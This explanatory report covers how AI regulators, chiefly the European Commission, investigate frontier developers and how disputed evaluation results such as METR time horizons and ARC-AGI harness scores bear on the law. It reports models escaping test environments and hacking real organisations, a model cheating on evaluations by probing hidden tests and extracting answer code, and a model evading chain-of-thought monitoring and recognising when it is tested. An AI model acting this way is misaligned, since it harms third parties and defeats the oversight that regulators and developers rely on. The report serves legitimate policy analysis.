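# How regulators investigate whether AI developers meet their safety obligations

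## What an investigation consists of, and two ways to run one

A growing number of places impose legal safety duties on companies that build the most capable AI models. Depending on the law, a developer may have to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish how it manages the risks, and report serious incidents to an authority. A regulator that suspects a breach must establish what happened, and often what the model can do, before it can impose a fine or order a change. Legal systems differ considerably in how regulators investigate and who has the final say on a disputed test result.

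Few of these investigative procedures have a track record for AI. The European Commission could start enforcing the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) only on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By then, there had already been incidents to investigate. An OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations (evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) attributes the Claude breaches to a misconfiguration that left the test environments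 connected to the live internet.

### Where the obligations come from

Some duties come directly from statutes written for AI, such as the AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives rule-making power to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

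California took a less direct approach. The big developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks, which state the risks a company tests for and the safeguards that follow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest of them to write and publish such a framework. Each company still drafts most of the content, but the law now requires it to comply with what it wrote.

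Older, general consumer-protection statutes also apply. They forbid businesses to deceive their customers, so an AI company can break them by advertising a safeguard its product lacks. Finally, a company may promise an authority certain measures to end a case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for AI Act cases, allows the European Commission to reopen a closed case if the developer fails to keep commitments that the Commission had made binding.

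The source of a duty determines what the regulator has to prove. In a consumer-protection case, the regulator must show that a statement misled people. Under a binding safety framework, it must show that the company failed to do what it promised in its framework document. A capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards become mandatory, raises the hardest question, which is what the model can actually do.

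### From the first tip to the courtroom

Investigations often start with the developer's own incident report. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, so the 15 days don't start until someone at the company notices the incident. Reports from outsiders can partly make up for this. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises developers of general-purpose models, runs an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers and can use it to ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. It also takes complaints from companies that have built a product on someone else's model and suspect the model's developer of an infringement, though Help Net Security notes that these companies have to give their names.

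Regulators can also learn of incidents from the press. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November 2026 that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents this way. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports as the AI Act requires, but that the reports had not provided an overall picture.

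The regulator next demands information from the company. In the EU it sends a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. American authorities use investigative subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony made before any lawsuit exists. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that one batch dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and that another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which of them happened in Europe. Such demands are quick and take little effort, but they produce the company's own account.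 The main safeguard is the threat of a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the documents don't settle the matter, the regulator can test the AI model itself by running it, much as an inspector would visit a factory. The AI Act gives the AI Office this power in such cases.

The regulator then writes down what it suspects. In the EU, this document is called the preliminary findings, and the company can reply before anything becomes final. After that, the regulator decides whether to impose a penalty, issue an order, or do neither. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the data-protection firm Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of AI Act enforcement. He also said that an order to stop using a system until its maker proves compliance could hurt more than a one-off payment. This is one vendor's guess,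 though he bases it on the early years of the EU's data-protection law. Finally, the company can challenge the regulator's decision in court.

*The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) argues that few cases under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how US federal agencies decide cases, reach a formal hearing. It treats the statute's informal and formal proceedings as stages of a single process, although lawyers usually read them as separate types, and argues that investigations, inspections and conferences resolve the vast majority of cases. Asimow's *Five Models of Administrative Adjudication* (2015), which compares how countries settle disputes between agencies and private parties, calls the preliminary investigation and the staff's first decision "phase zero". Asimow says little about this phase because it is difficult to research and mostly unconstrained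 by law. This is a little worrying for AI enforcement, since so much of it has been phase zero so far. In autumn 2026 a European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was reading the replies. Bloomberg also reported that formal investigations were coming, possibly not before January (summarised in German as *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*).

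### Inquisitorial and adversarial procedure

There are two basic ways to organise an investigation. In an inquisitorial procedure, the authority that decides the case also gathers and tests the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral person or body decides between them. Both have a fact-finder, the person or body that decides disputed facts. An inquisitorial fact-finder has usually been working on the case for months, while an adversarial one ideally starts with no knowledge of it.

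Asimow illustrates the difference by imagining how several legal systems would handle the same dispute about a ferry. A transport ministry licenses ferry operators on condition that they dump no waste in the water. Ed, a former employee, says he saw his boss, Cap, dump waste. Cap denies it and points out that he had fired Ed for incompetence. In the typical American arrangement, lawyers for the ministry and for Cap argue the case before a hearing officer, who works for the ministry but took no part in the investigation. In the EU arrangement, the investigators run the hearing as part of their investigation, and Cap has to change their minds. In Britain or Australia, a tribunal independent of the ministry would reconsider the decision.

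In a technical dispute, the choice between an adversarial and an inquisitorial process determines who needs the expertise. LSU Law's *Inquisitorial versus Adversarial* describes a common-law judge as a referee, not an expert in the subject. Jurors are chosen for impartiality rather than knowledge. Such a court learns about an AI model only from the experts the two sides bring, so if one side cannot afford good experts, the court will lack evidence it needs. An inquisitorial authority can employ its own engineers and order the tests it wants. The worry is that the same people may spend a year building a case and then judge its merits.

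American systems are adversarial by default and European ones inquisitorial, but in practice both mix the two approaches, as Asimow admits. European courts have added defence rights, such as access to the file and a fair hearing, to the Commission's inquisitorial competition cases, which he attributes largely to British objections when the UK joined. An independent hearing officer now presides over the oral hearing in those cases, but the investigators still draft the decision. American disability-benefit cases are partly inquisitorial, because the government usually sends no lawyer and the hearing officer has to look after both sides' interests and then rule. In *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a report for the US Congress, Harrington and Sheffner (2021) find that the vast majority of federal agency adjudications depart from the formal trial-type model.

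State enforcement against AI developers mixes the two approaches. A state attorney general who suspects a developer first investigates much as an inquisitor would, sending subpoenas, interviewing staff, perhaps commissioning a test, and forming a view. But to get a penalty over the company's objection, she has to sue, and she then becomes one of two parties. Each side can compel evidence from the other in discovery, so the company can demand to see how her experts ran their test. The test result is only evidence, and a judge or jury decides whom to believe. The European Commission, by contrast, makes the decision itself and can adopt a test result as a finding. A court reviews the case only if the company challenges the decision.

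### Who has to prove what, and how well

In a hypothetical case, a statute requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a protected computer network without human help. A developer tests its model 50 times, sees no successful break-in, and releases it without the safeguards. The regulator then runs its own version of the test 50 times, and the model breaks in four times. The developer objects that the regulator's network was unrealistically weak. The regulator answers that the developer gave the model poor tools. Both are being honest, but testers can get different results from the same model.

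If the fact-finder hears all this and cannot decide, the burden of proof (the duty to prove a fact) determines who loses. The accuser normally carries that burden, so the regulator would lose and the developer could keep selling. If the statute instead required developers to show that their models fall below the threshold, the developer would lose on the same evidence. Medicines are regulated roughly this way, since a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe before selling it.

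Now suppose the fact-finder does lean one way, and is about 65 percent confident that the model can break in. Whether that suffices depends on the standard of proof, which is how convinced a fact-finder must be. The ordinary standard in American civil cases is "more likely than not", and 65 percent clears it. American courts ask for "clear and convincing" evidence in some weightier matters, such as committing a person to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, and 65 percent would probably fall short. It would certainly fall short of the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. (Courts attach no official percentages to the two higher standards. The figures only serve to show the order.)

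Suppose the regulator finds the facts itself and rules against the developer, who then goes to court. After reading the file, the judges put the probability that the regulator's finding is correct at 40 percent. Whether they may overturn it depends on the standard of review, meaning how closely a court re-examines an authority's findings. A court with full power over the facts would overturn the decision. A deferential court asks only whether a reasonable authority could have reached the finding, and four break-ins out of 50 would very likely be enough to uphold it, even though the judges themselves would have decided otherwise. American courts generally defer to agencies' findings of fact. Asimow names China, Argentina and Japan among the countries whose courts may substitute their own judgment.

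He also distinguishes "closed" from "open" systems, a difference that matters more for AI than for ferries. In a closed system, which is how he classes both the United States and the EU, the court looks only at evidence that was already before the agency. In an open system, either side can introduce new evidence. If our developer spends the following year on a much better test, runs it 500 times and sees no break-in, only an open court can consider the result. This will come up, because test methods for AI models change quickly. In a closed and deferential system, the tests run during the investigation may well decide the case, so a company that holds back its best evidence for the judges makes a serious mistake.

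### The developer has the evidence

The ministry in the ferry example can send someone to the pier. An AI regulator starts with less access, because the developer holds the model, the logs of what it did, and most of the people who know how to test it. Until August 2026 the EU depended largely on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that, as of May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had led to no access. Only Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had been able to test Mythos directly.

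The Commission can now demand access to a model, including, if necessary, its weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on). But it also needs engineers and computers to use that access. It is still building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

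In Lisbon, Virkkunen added that the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents have been doing. A company can evidently hold the logs without having read them, and a demand for information can only produce what someone there knows or bothers to look up.

This imbalance is the best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers. They can run the missing test at far lower cost than anyone else, and a rule that lets them win whenever there is little evidence gives them a reason to produce little. But the developer would then have to prove a negative. Even if it shows that 500 attempts failed, the regulator can always reply that a tester with better tools might succeed on the next one.

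## How one evaluation can give several results

In the hypothetical break-in case, the developer and the regulator disagreed after running different tests. But a single tester can also get several results from one test on one model. This happened in June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) gives three estimates of how long a task the model could handle, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest.

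### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. A model with an eight-hour horizon has roughly even odds on a task that would take a skilled person eight hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

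METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts as the human time for each task. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. METR then runs the model six times on each task through a harness (the software, tools and settings through which a model runs during an evaluation). A program can check each answer, so every run ends as a pass or a fail.

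The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and fails. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely.

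Suppose h is 11.3 hours and β is 0.6, which is about the slope that METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply. The curve predicts success on 81 percent of attempts at one-hour tasks and 32 percent of attempts at 40-hour tasks. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours at 50 percent reliability but only a little over an hour at 80 percent, so a law with a threshold in hours would also have to specify a success rate.

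Evaluators calculate h as the point where the curve crosses 50 percent rather than observing it directly, and a few results can move the curve a lot. *How to game the METR plot* gives an example from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60 percent of the tasks that take humans one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. It solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

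The problem gets worse at longer time horizons. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

### One set of runs, three scoring rules

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

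METR counts such runs as failures by default. It also calculated what the result would be if it excluded them or counted them as successes.

A hypothetical statute requires extra safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours, or one working week. The table applies this threshold to METR's figures. The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that METR considers compatible with the data.

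| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Estimate above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported | Yes |

Every row uses the same model and runs, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the estimate crosses the threshold. The developer clearly owes the safeguards if cheating counts as success, but not if it counts as failure, although in that case the top of the interval just reaches 40 hours.

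If METR discards the cheating runs, the answer also depends on the standard of proof. The best estimate is well above 40 hours, which might satisfy a judge who asks only what is more likely than not. But the interval ranges from less than two working days to more than five working years, which is hard to call clear and convincing evidence. It is so wide because discarding the runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

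METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even without the cheating, this test would have been a poor fit for a 40-hour threshold because it contains no 40-hour tasks. A legislature that wants a threshold in hours should probably first check how long the tasks in the available tests are.

### The harness

Unlike the scoring rule, which is applied after the runs, the harness affects the runs themselves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

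The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes and carry them through the game, but it has to choose what to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with its developer's own tools.

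The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings, but this explains very little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 98.6 percent on the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapter even with reasoning switched off. A legal threshold of 90 percent would cover Astra at every reasoning setting on the adapter and at none on the Standard harness.

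TNW also admits that its launch coverage got this wrong. It compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. A regulator that compares a new model with an older one can easily make the same mistake.

OpenAI had disputed Sol's low scores in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings were retained reasoning and compression of long conversations. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI wanted the higher score in this case, but if a high score triggered expensive safeguards, it would have a reason to prefer the Standard harness, and it could honestly defend that choice as the like-for-like comparison.

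If the law is there to protect people from what a model can do, the stronger harness seems right for a regulator to use, because customers and attackers will use whatever works. The objection is that this is unfair, because the test would partly measure the tools. Two developers with equally capable models might end up on different sides of the threshold because one of them built better memory features. But those tools also make the model more dangerous, so the objection looks weak for a safety threshold and much stronger for a public ranking.

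It is also not obvious which harness is strongest. ARC Prize tested Astra on a third, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code, and Astra built small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A law could refer to the best harness available to customers on the day of release, which people can at least look up.

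### Taking a disputed result apart

A dispute over whether a model can do something, like the one over Sol, involves several questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Investigators can usually establish what happened in the runs from the logs. METR flags suspicious runs with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and several people then review them. If OpenAI had denied that Sol extracted the hidden source code, anyone with the record of that run could have checked. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes similar work on GPT-5, in which an AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

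This works only if the tester gets the full record. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries from request to request, so outsiders have less to read from the harness with the best scores. The records may also become less informative. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and that it shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated.

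Even when everyone agrees on what happened in a run, the logs can't show how to score it. There is an argument for each of METR's three options. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, which supports counting the run as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so this scoring may make a model that cheats a lot look weaker than it is. Discarding the runs avoids both problems, but if cheating is more common on hard tasks, the remaining tasks are no longer a fair sample. And if the law is about hacking, breaking into the test environment arguably demonstrates the dangerous ability better than the task itself does.

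People have to agree on this rule before the test, because once the results are in, each side knows which rule would give the result it wants. METR did have a rule in advance, which supports the 11.3-hour figure, but METR wasn't willing to endorse that figure. So people should probably also agree in advance on when a test is void, for example if the model cheats on more than a certain share of the long tasks. The tester would then fix the bugs, rewrite the instructions and start again. This could help a good deal, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

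The shape of the curve also needs to be agreed in advance. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its 50 percent point to longer tasks. According to METR, other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

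Sampling error is the part of the variation that reruns can reduce. In the break-in case, the developer saw no successes in 50 attempts and the regulator saw four. Suppose both had used the same setup, and the model's true success rate was 5 percent. A tester would then see no successes in 50 attempts about 8 percent of the time, and four or more about 24 percent of the time, so two honest testers could get these different results by chance. With 500 attempts, each would expect about 25 successes, and zero would be practically impossible.

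But more attempts at the same tasks don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. METR thinks this is the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from just under 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Only new tasks would reduce this error, and long tasks are expensive to build and time.

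The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), one pseudonymous blogger's analysis, estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size could lower the 71-hour estimate to 31 hours, below the invented 40-hour threshold. Neither of the other two estimates would cross it.

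Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full capability, is harder to settle. A rerun with better tools can prove that the first test missed something, as OpenAI's did with Sol's puzzle games, but a rerun that finds nothing new can't prove that nothing was missed. METR tunes its harness on a small set of practice tasks before the real test and checks afterwards whether the model had a large enough text budget, but it has to stop at some point. A regulator would too, so the law or a technical standard could fix the amount of effort in advance, say as a number of engineer-weeks and a computing budget. The result would then be the best performance found with that effort, which may be less than the model's full capability.

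### Whether the result meets the threshold

Even with all of this settled, someone has to make a legal judgment about whether the result is what the law was meant to cover. METR made a similar judgment about Sol without a reliable horizon for the model. It concluded that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. A judge might well reason in the same way, but would want to know how OpenAI, which supplied those other scores, had produced them.

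The terms of the evaluation would matter in court as well. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review, which it understood to be about confidential information. It also says that OpenAI could have legally blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public material, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

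The hardest legal question may be which tasks count. METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents had succeeded in October on 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35 percent of its four-to-eight-hour ones. At those rates, the 50% horizon is probably a few hours at most, compared with the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest scoring gave an older model in June. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. That may be too strong, because the two sets of tasks measure different things, and a model that fails at messy office work could still be very good at breaking into networks. For a law about automated AI research, though, OpenAI's internal tasks seem more relevant.

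METR has started to add messier tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models design an AI evaluation and METR's researchers grade it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR staff considered none of these designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Because people grade this task, the score is an expert opinion, and a company that dislikes it can hire an expert who grades differently.

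## How the European Commission investigates a model provider

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents, test its model and fine it, all without asking a court first. (The Act calls the developer a "provider".)

### From an alert to a recall

Articles 90 to 93 of the Act contain the Commission's main powers, roughly in the order it would use them. "Systemic risk" here means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control.

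| Article | Step | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel sends a "qualified alert" | The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it is capable enough to carry the extra duties |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents or information | The Commission needs them to check whether the provider complies |
| 92 | The Commission evaluates the model | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
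| 93 | The Commission requests changes, or tells the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate |

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, whom the European Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. A simple majority of the panel can adopt an alert, which must give the facts and the reasons for the suspicion. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert and can act without one.

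Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts in the year before August 2026, while it still lacked full investigative powers. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

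A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, what the Commission wants to know, the deadline, and the possible fines. If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A provider gains little by answering slowly, because under the European Commission's implementing regulation each request restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can fine the provider, normally up to a maximum of ten years.

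It is less clear whether the Commission can question a provider's engineers. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. But Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises only for certain AI systems (finished products), such as those whose maker also built the underlying model. ChatGPT is presumably one of these, so the Commission may find it easier to question OpenAI's staff about ChatGPT than about an unreleased model.

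The measures in Article 93 are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Somewhat oddly, the article sets no such condition for asking a provider to take the model off the market. The Commission would probably want test results before it requested this, if only because a court would ask for them.

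Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The higher cap of 7 percent applies to other violations, such as selling a prohibited AI system. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The same cap applies to breaching a safety duty, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, and denying access to a model. A company that expects the requested documents to prove a serious breach might therefore prefer to be fined for withholding them.

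### Access to the model

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model through an API (the channel through which other software sends requests to the model) or through other technical means, including source code. Chapter II of the implementing regulation specifies that the Commission can demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and the regulation doesn't limit it to that.

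The kind of access the Commission needs depends on what is in dispute. If it only wants to repeat a published test, access through an API may be enough. With the weights, it can run the model on its own machines and train it further to see whether a safeguard is hiding some of the model's abilities. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help it check that it is testing the same model customers use.

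The access has to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so a provider might argue that the Commission doesn't need the weights to check a benchmark score. It might also point out that Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the Act does. The second argument looks weak, because Article 92's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad.

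The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede" the evaluation. The regulation gives no examples, but a limit of a few requests per hour would surely count, and so would a filter that refuses every hacking request if the Commission were testing the model's hacking ability. The Commission can prevent some disputes over what counts by specifying the minimum speed and volume of access in its decision.

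Memory features like those that greatly helped GPT-6 Astra with ARC Prize's puzzle games are a harder case. If a provider gave the Commission the model without such tools, it could say that the model was unrestricted. The Commission could answer that it is entitled to the tools because the provider's employees have them. The Commission could avoid this dispute by listing the tools in its access decision.

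The Commission may also require the provider to disable any logging that could track what the Commission's testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that saw the test questions could train the model to do well on them, or start preparing its defence before the tests ended. But the logs are also the best evidence of what happened in a run. Without the provider's copy, the Commission's record may be the only one, and the provider will have to obtain it later through its right to see the case file.

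Chapter II doesn't say how the Commission should run or score a test, including how many attempts to make, how much effort to spend on elicitation, or whether a run in which the model cheats counts as a success, a failure or nothing. METR got widely different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol by changing only how it scored cheating. The Commission could publish its scoring rules before a test, but Chapter II doesn't require it to.

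### Who runs the tests

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts by publishing a call for applications and keeping a standing list of suitable candidates, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or by buying the work through the EU's ordinary procurement procedure.

The Commission must consider whether each expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider under investigation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It also takes into account whether it has appointed the expert before, presumably because an expert who depends on the Commission for work may also be biased. The expert must declare any interests and keep the provider's secrets.

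None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test the most capable models, since developers give them access to those models. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under an agreement with OpenAI, so the Commission would have to weigh that agreement if it wanted to hire METR within the following year. The rule does cover contracts with competitors, which is useful because an evaluator that gets its income from Anthropic might be biased in a case against OpenAI.

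A provider can object to an expert by sending the Commission "reasoned observations". The Commission can dismiss the expert on the basis of these observations only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria. This strict standard makes it harder for a provider to delay a test by objecting to one expert after another, but a provider with a plausible but unproven suspicion has to accept the expert and raise the matter again after the test. If the expert's circumstances change after the appointment, serious doubt about independence is enough for dismissal. The regulation's clause on dismissal refers to the wrong paragraph for providers' objections.

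The Commission has limited staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AP reported at the end of July that the Commission was adding 38 people, yet The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at around 125 in October. The counts may cover different groups of staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the staffing is nowhere near sufficient.

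American export controls can delay the Commission's access to a model, and more staff wouldn't fix that. According to The New Indian Express, the EU needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A provider could then face a European fine for withholding a model and an American penalty for sharing it. The implementing regulation doesn't address this conflict. It does allow "internal access", so the testers might be able to work at the provider's site in the United States, but the Commission would then depend on the provider's machines.

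### Emergency measures

A full investigation could easily take longer than a new model takes to reach millions of users. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

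This is a much lower standard than a fine requires. If a model broke into a test network in four of 50 attempts, the Commission could probably act on those four successes while it and the provider were still arguing about whether the network was realistic. The provider might lose months of sales because of a result that later turned out to be wrong. But if the Commission waited for certainty, the model could do damage in the meantime.

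Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for such an order and doesn't mention a prior hearing. The article may also be open to legal challenge, because the regulation is based mainly on two paragraphs of the AI Act, one in the article on evaluations and one in the article on fines. A provider could argue that the power to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines doesn't include the power to ban a model temporarily. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that Article 5(3) only specifies when it may do so.

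### The first requests

The Commission was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers took effect. On 31 July 2026, officials told reporters that the two companies had briefed them on the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The Commission then sent its first formal requests in late August. Euractiv reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but the first batch must have been sent earlier if Euractiv had reported it by the 26th.

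Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how providers protect their models and buildings to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. She also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. She didn't name the providers that received requests. Some received none because the Commission had been talking closely with them in the preceding months.

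Accounts of how many companies received requests don't quite match. Euractiv and Mondaq count more than 30 companies in the copyright batch alone, while The New Indian Express gives "over 30" as the total for all topics. In an October interview with European news agencies, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

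On 9 October, the Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel about models that had escaped their developers' control. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that Virkkunen told the panel the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by the broadcaster Euronews, the experts warned her that leading developers had inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported.

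Accounts also differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents themselves. Constantin and Bot Mutiny both relay Euronews' account of mid-October, in which the AI Office sent requests to the two companies after finding their voluntary documents insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also dates the questions about the incidents to October. But Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent its specific questions "last Friday", which was 6 November. She said the earlier requests were about general safety practices, and the companies had already answered them. Her account is probably more reliable, since she runs the investigation and was speaking only days later.

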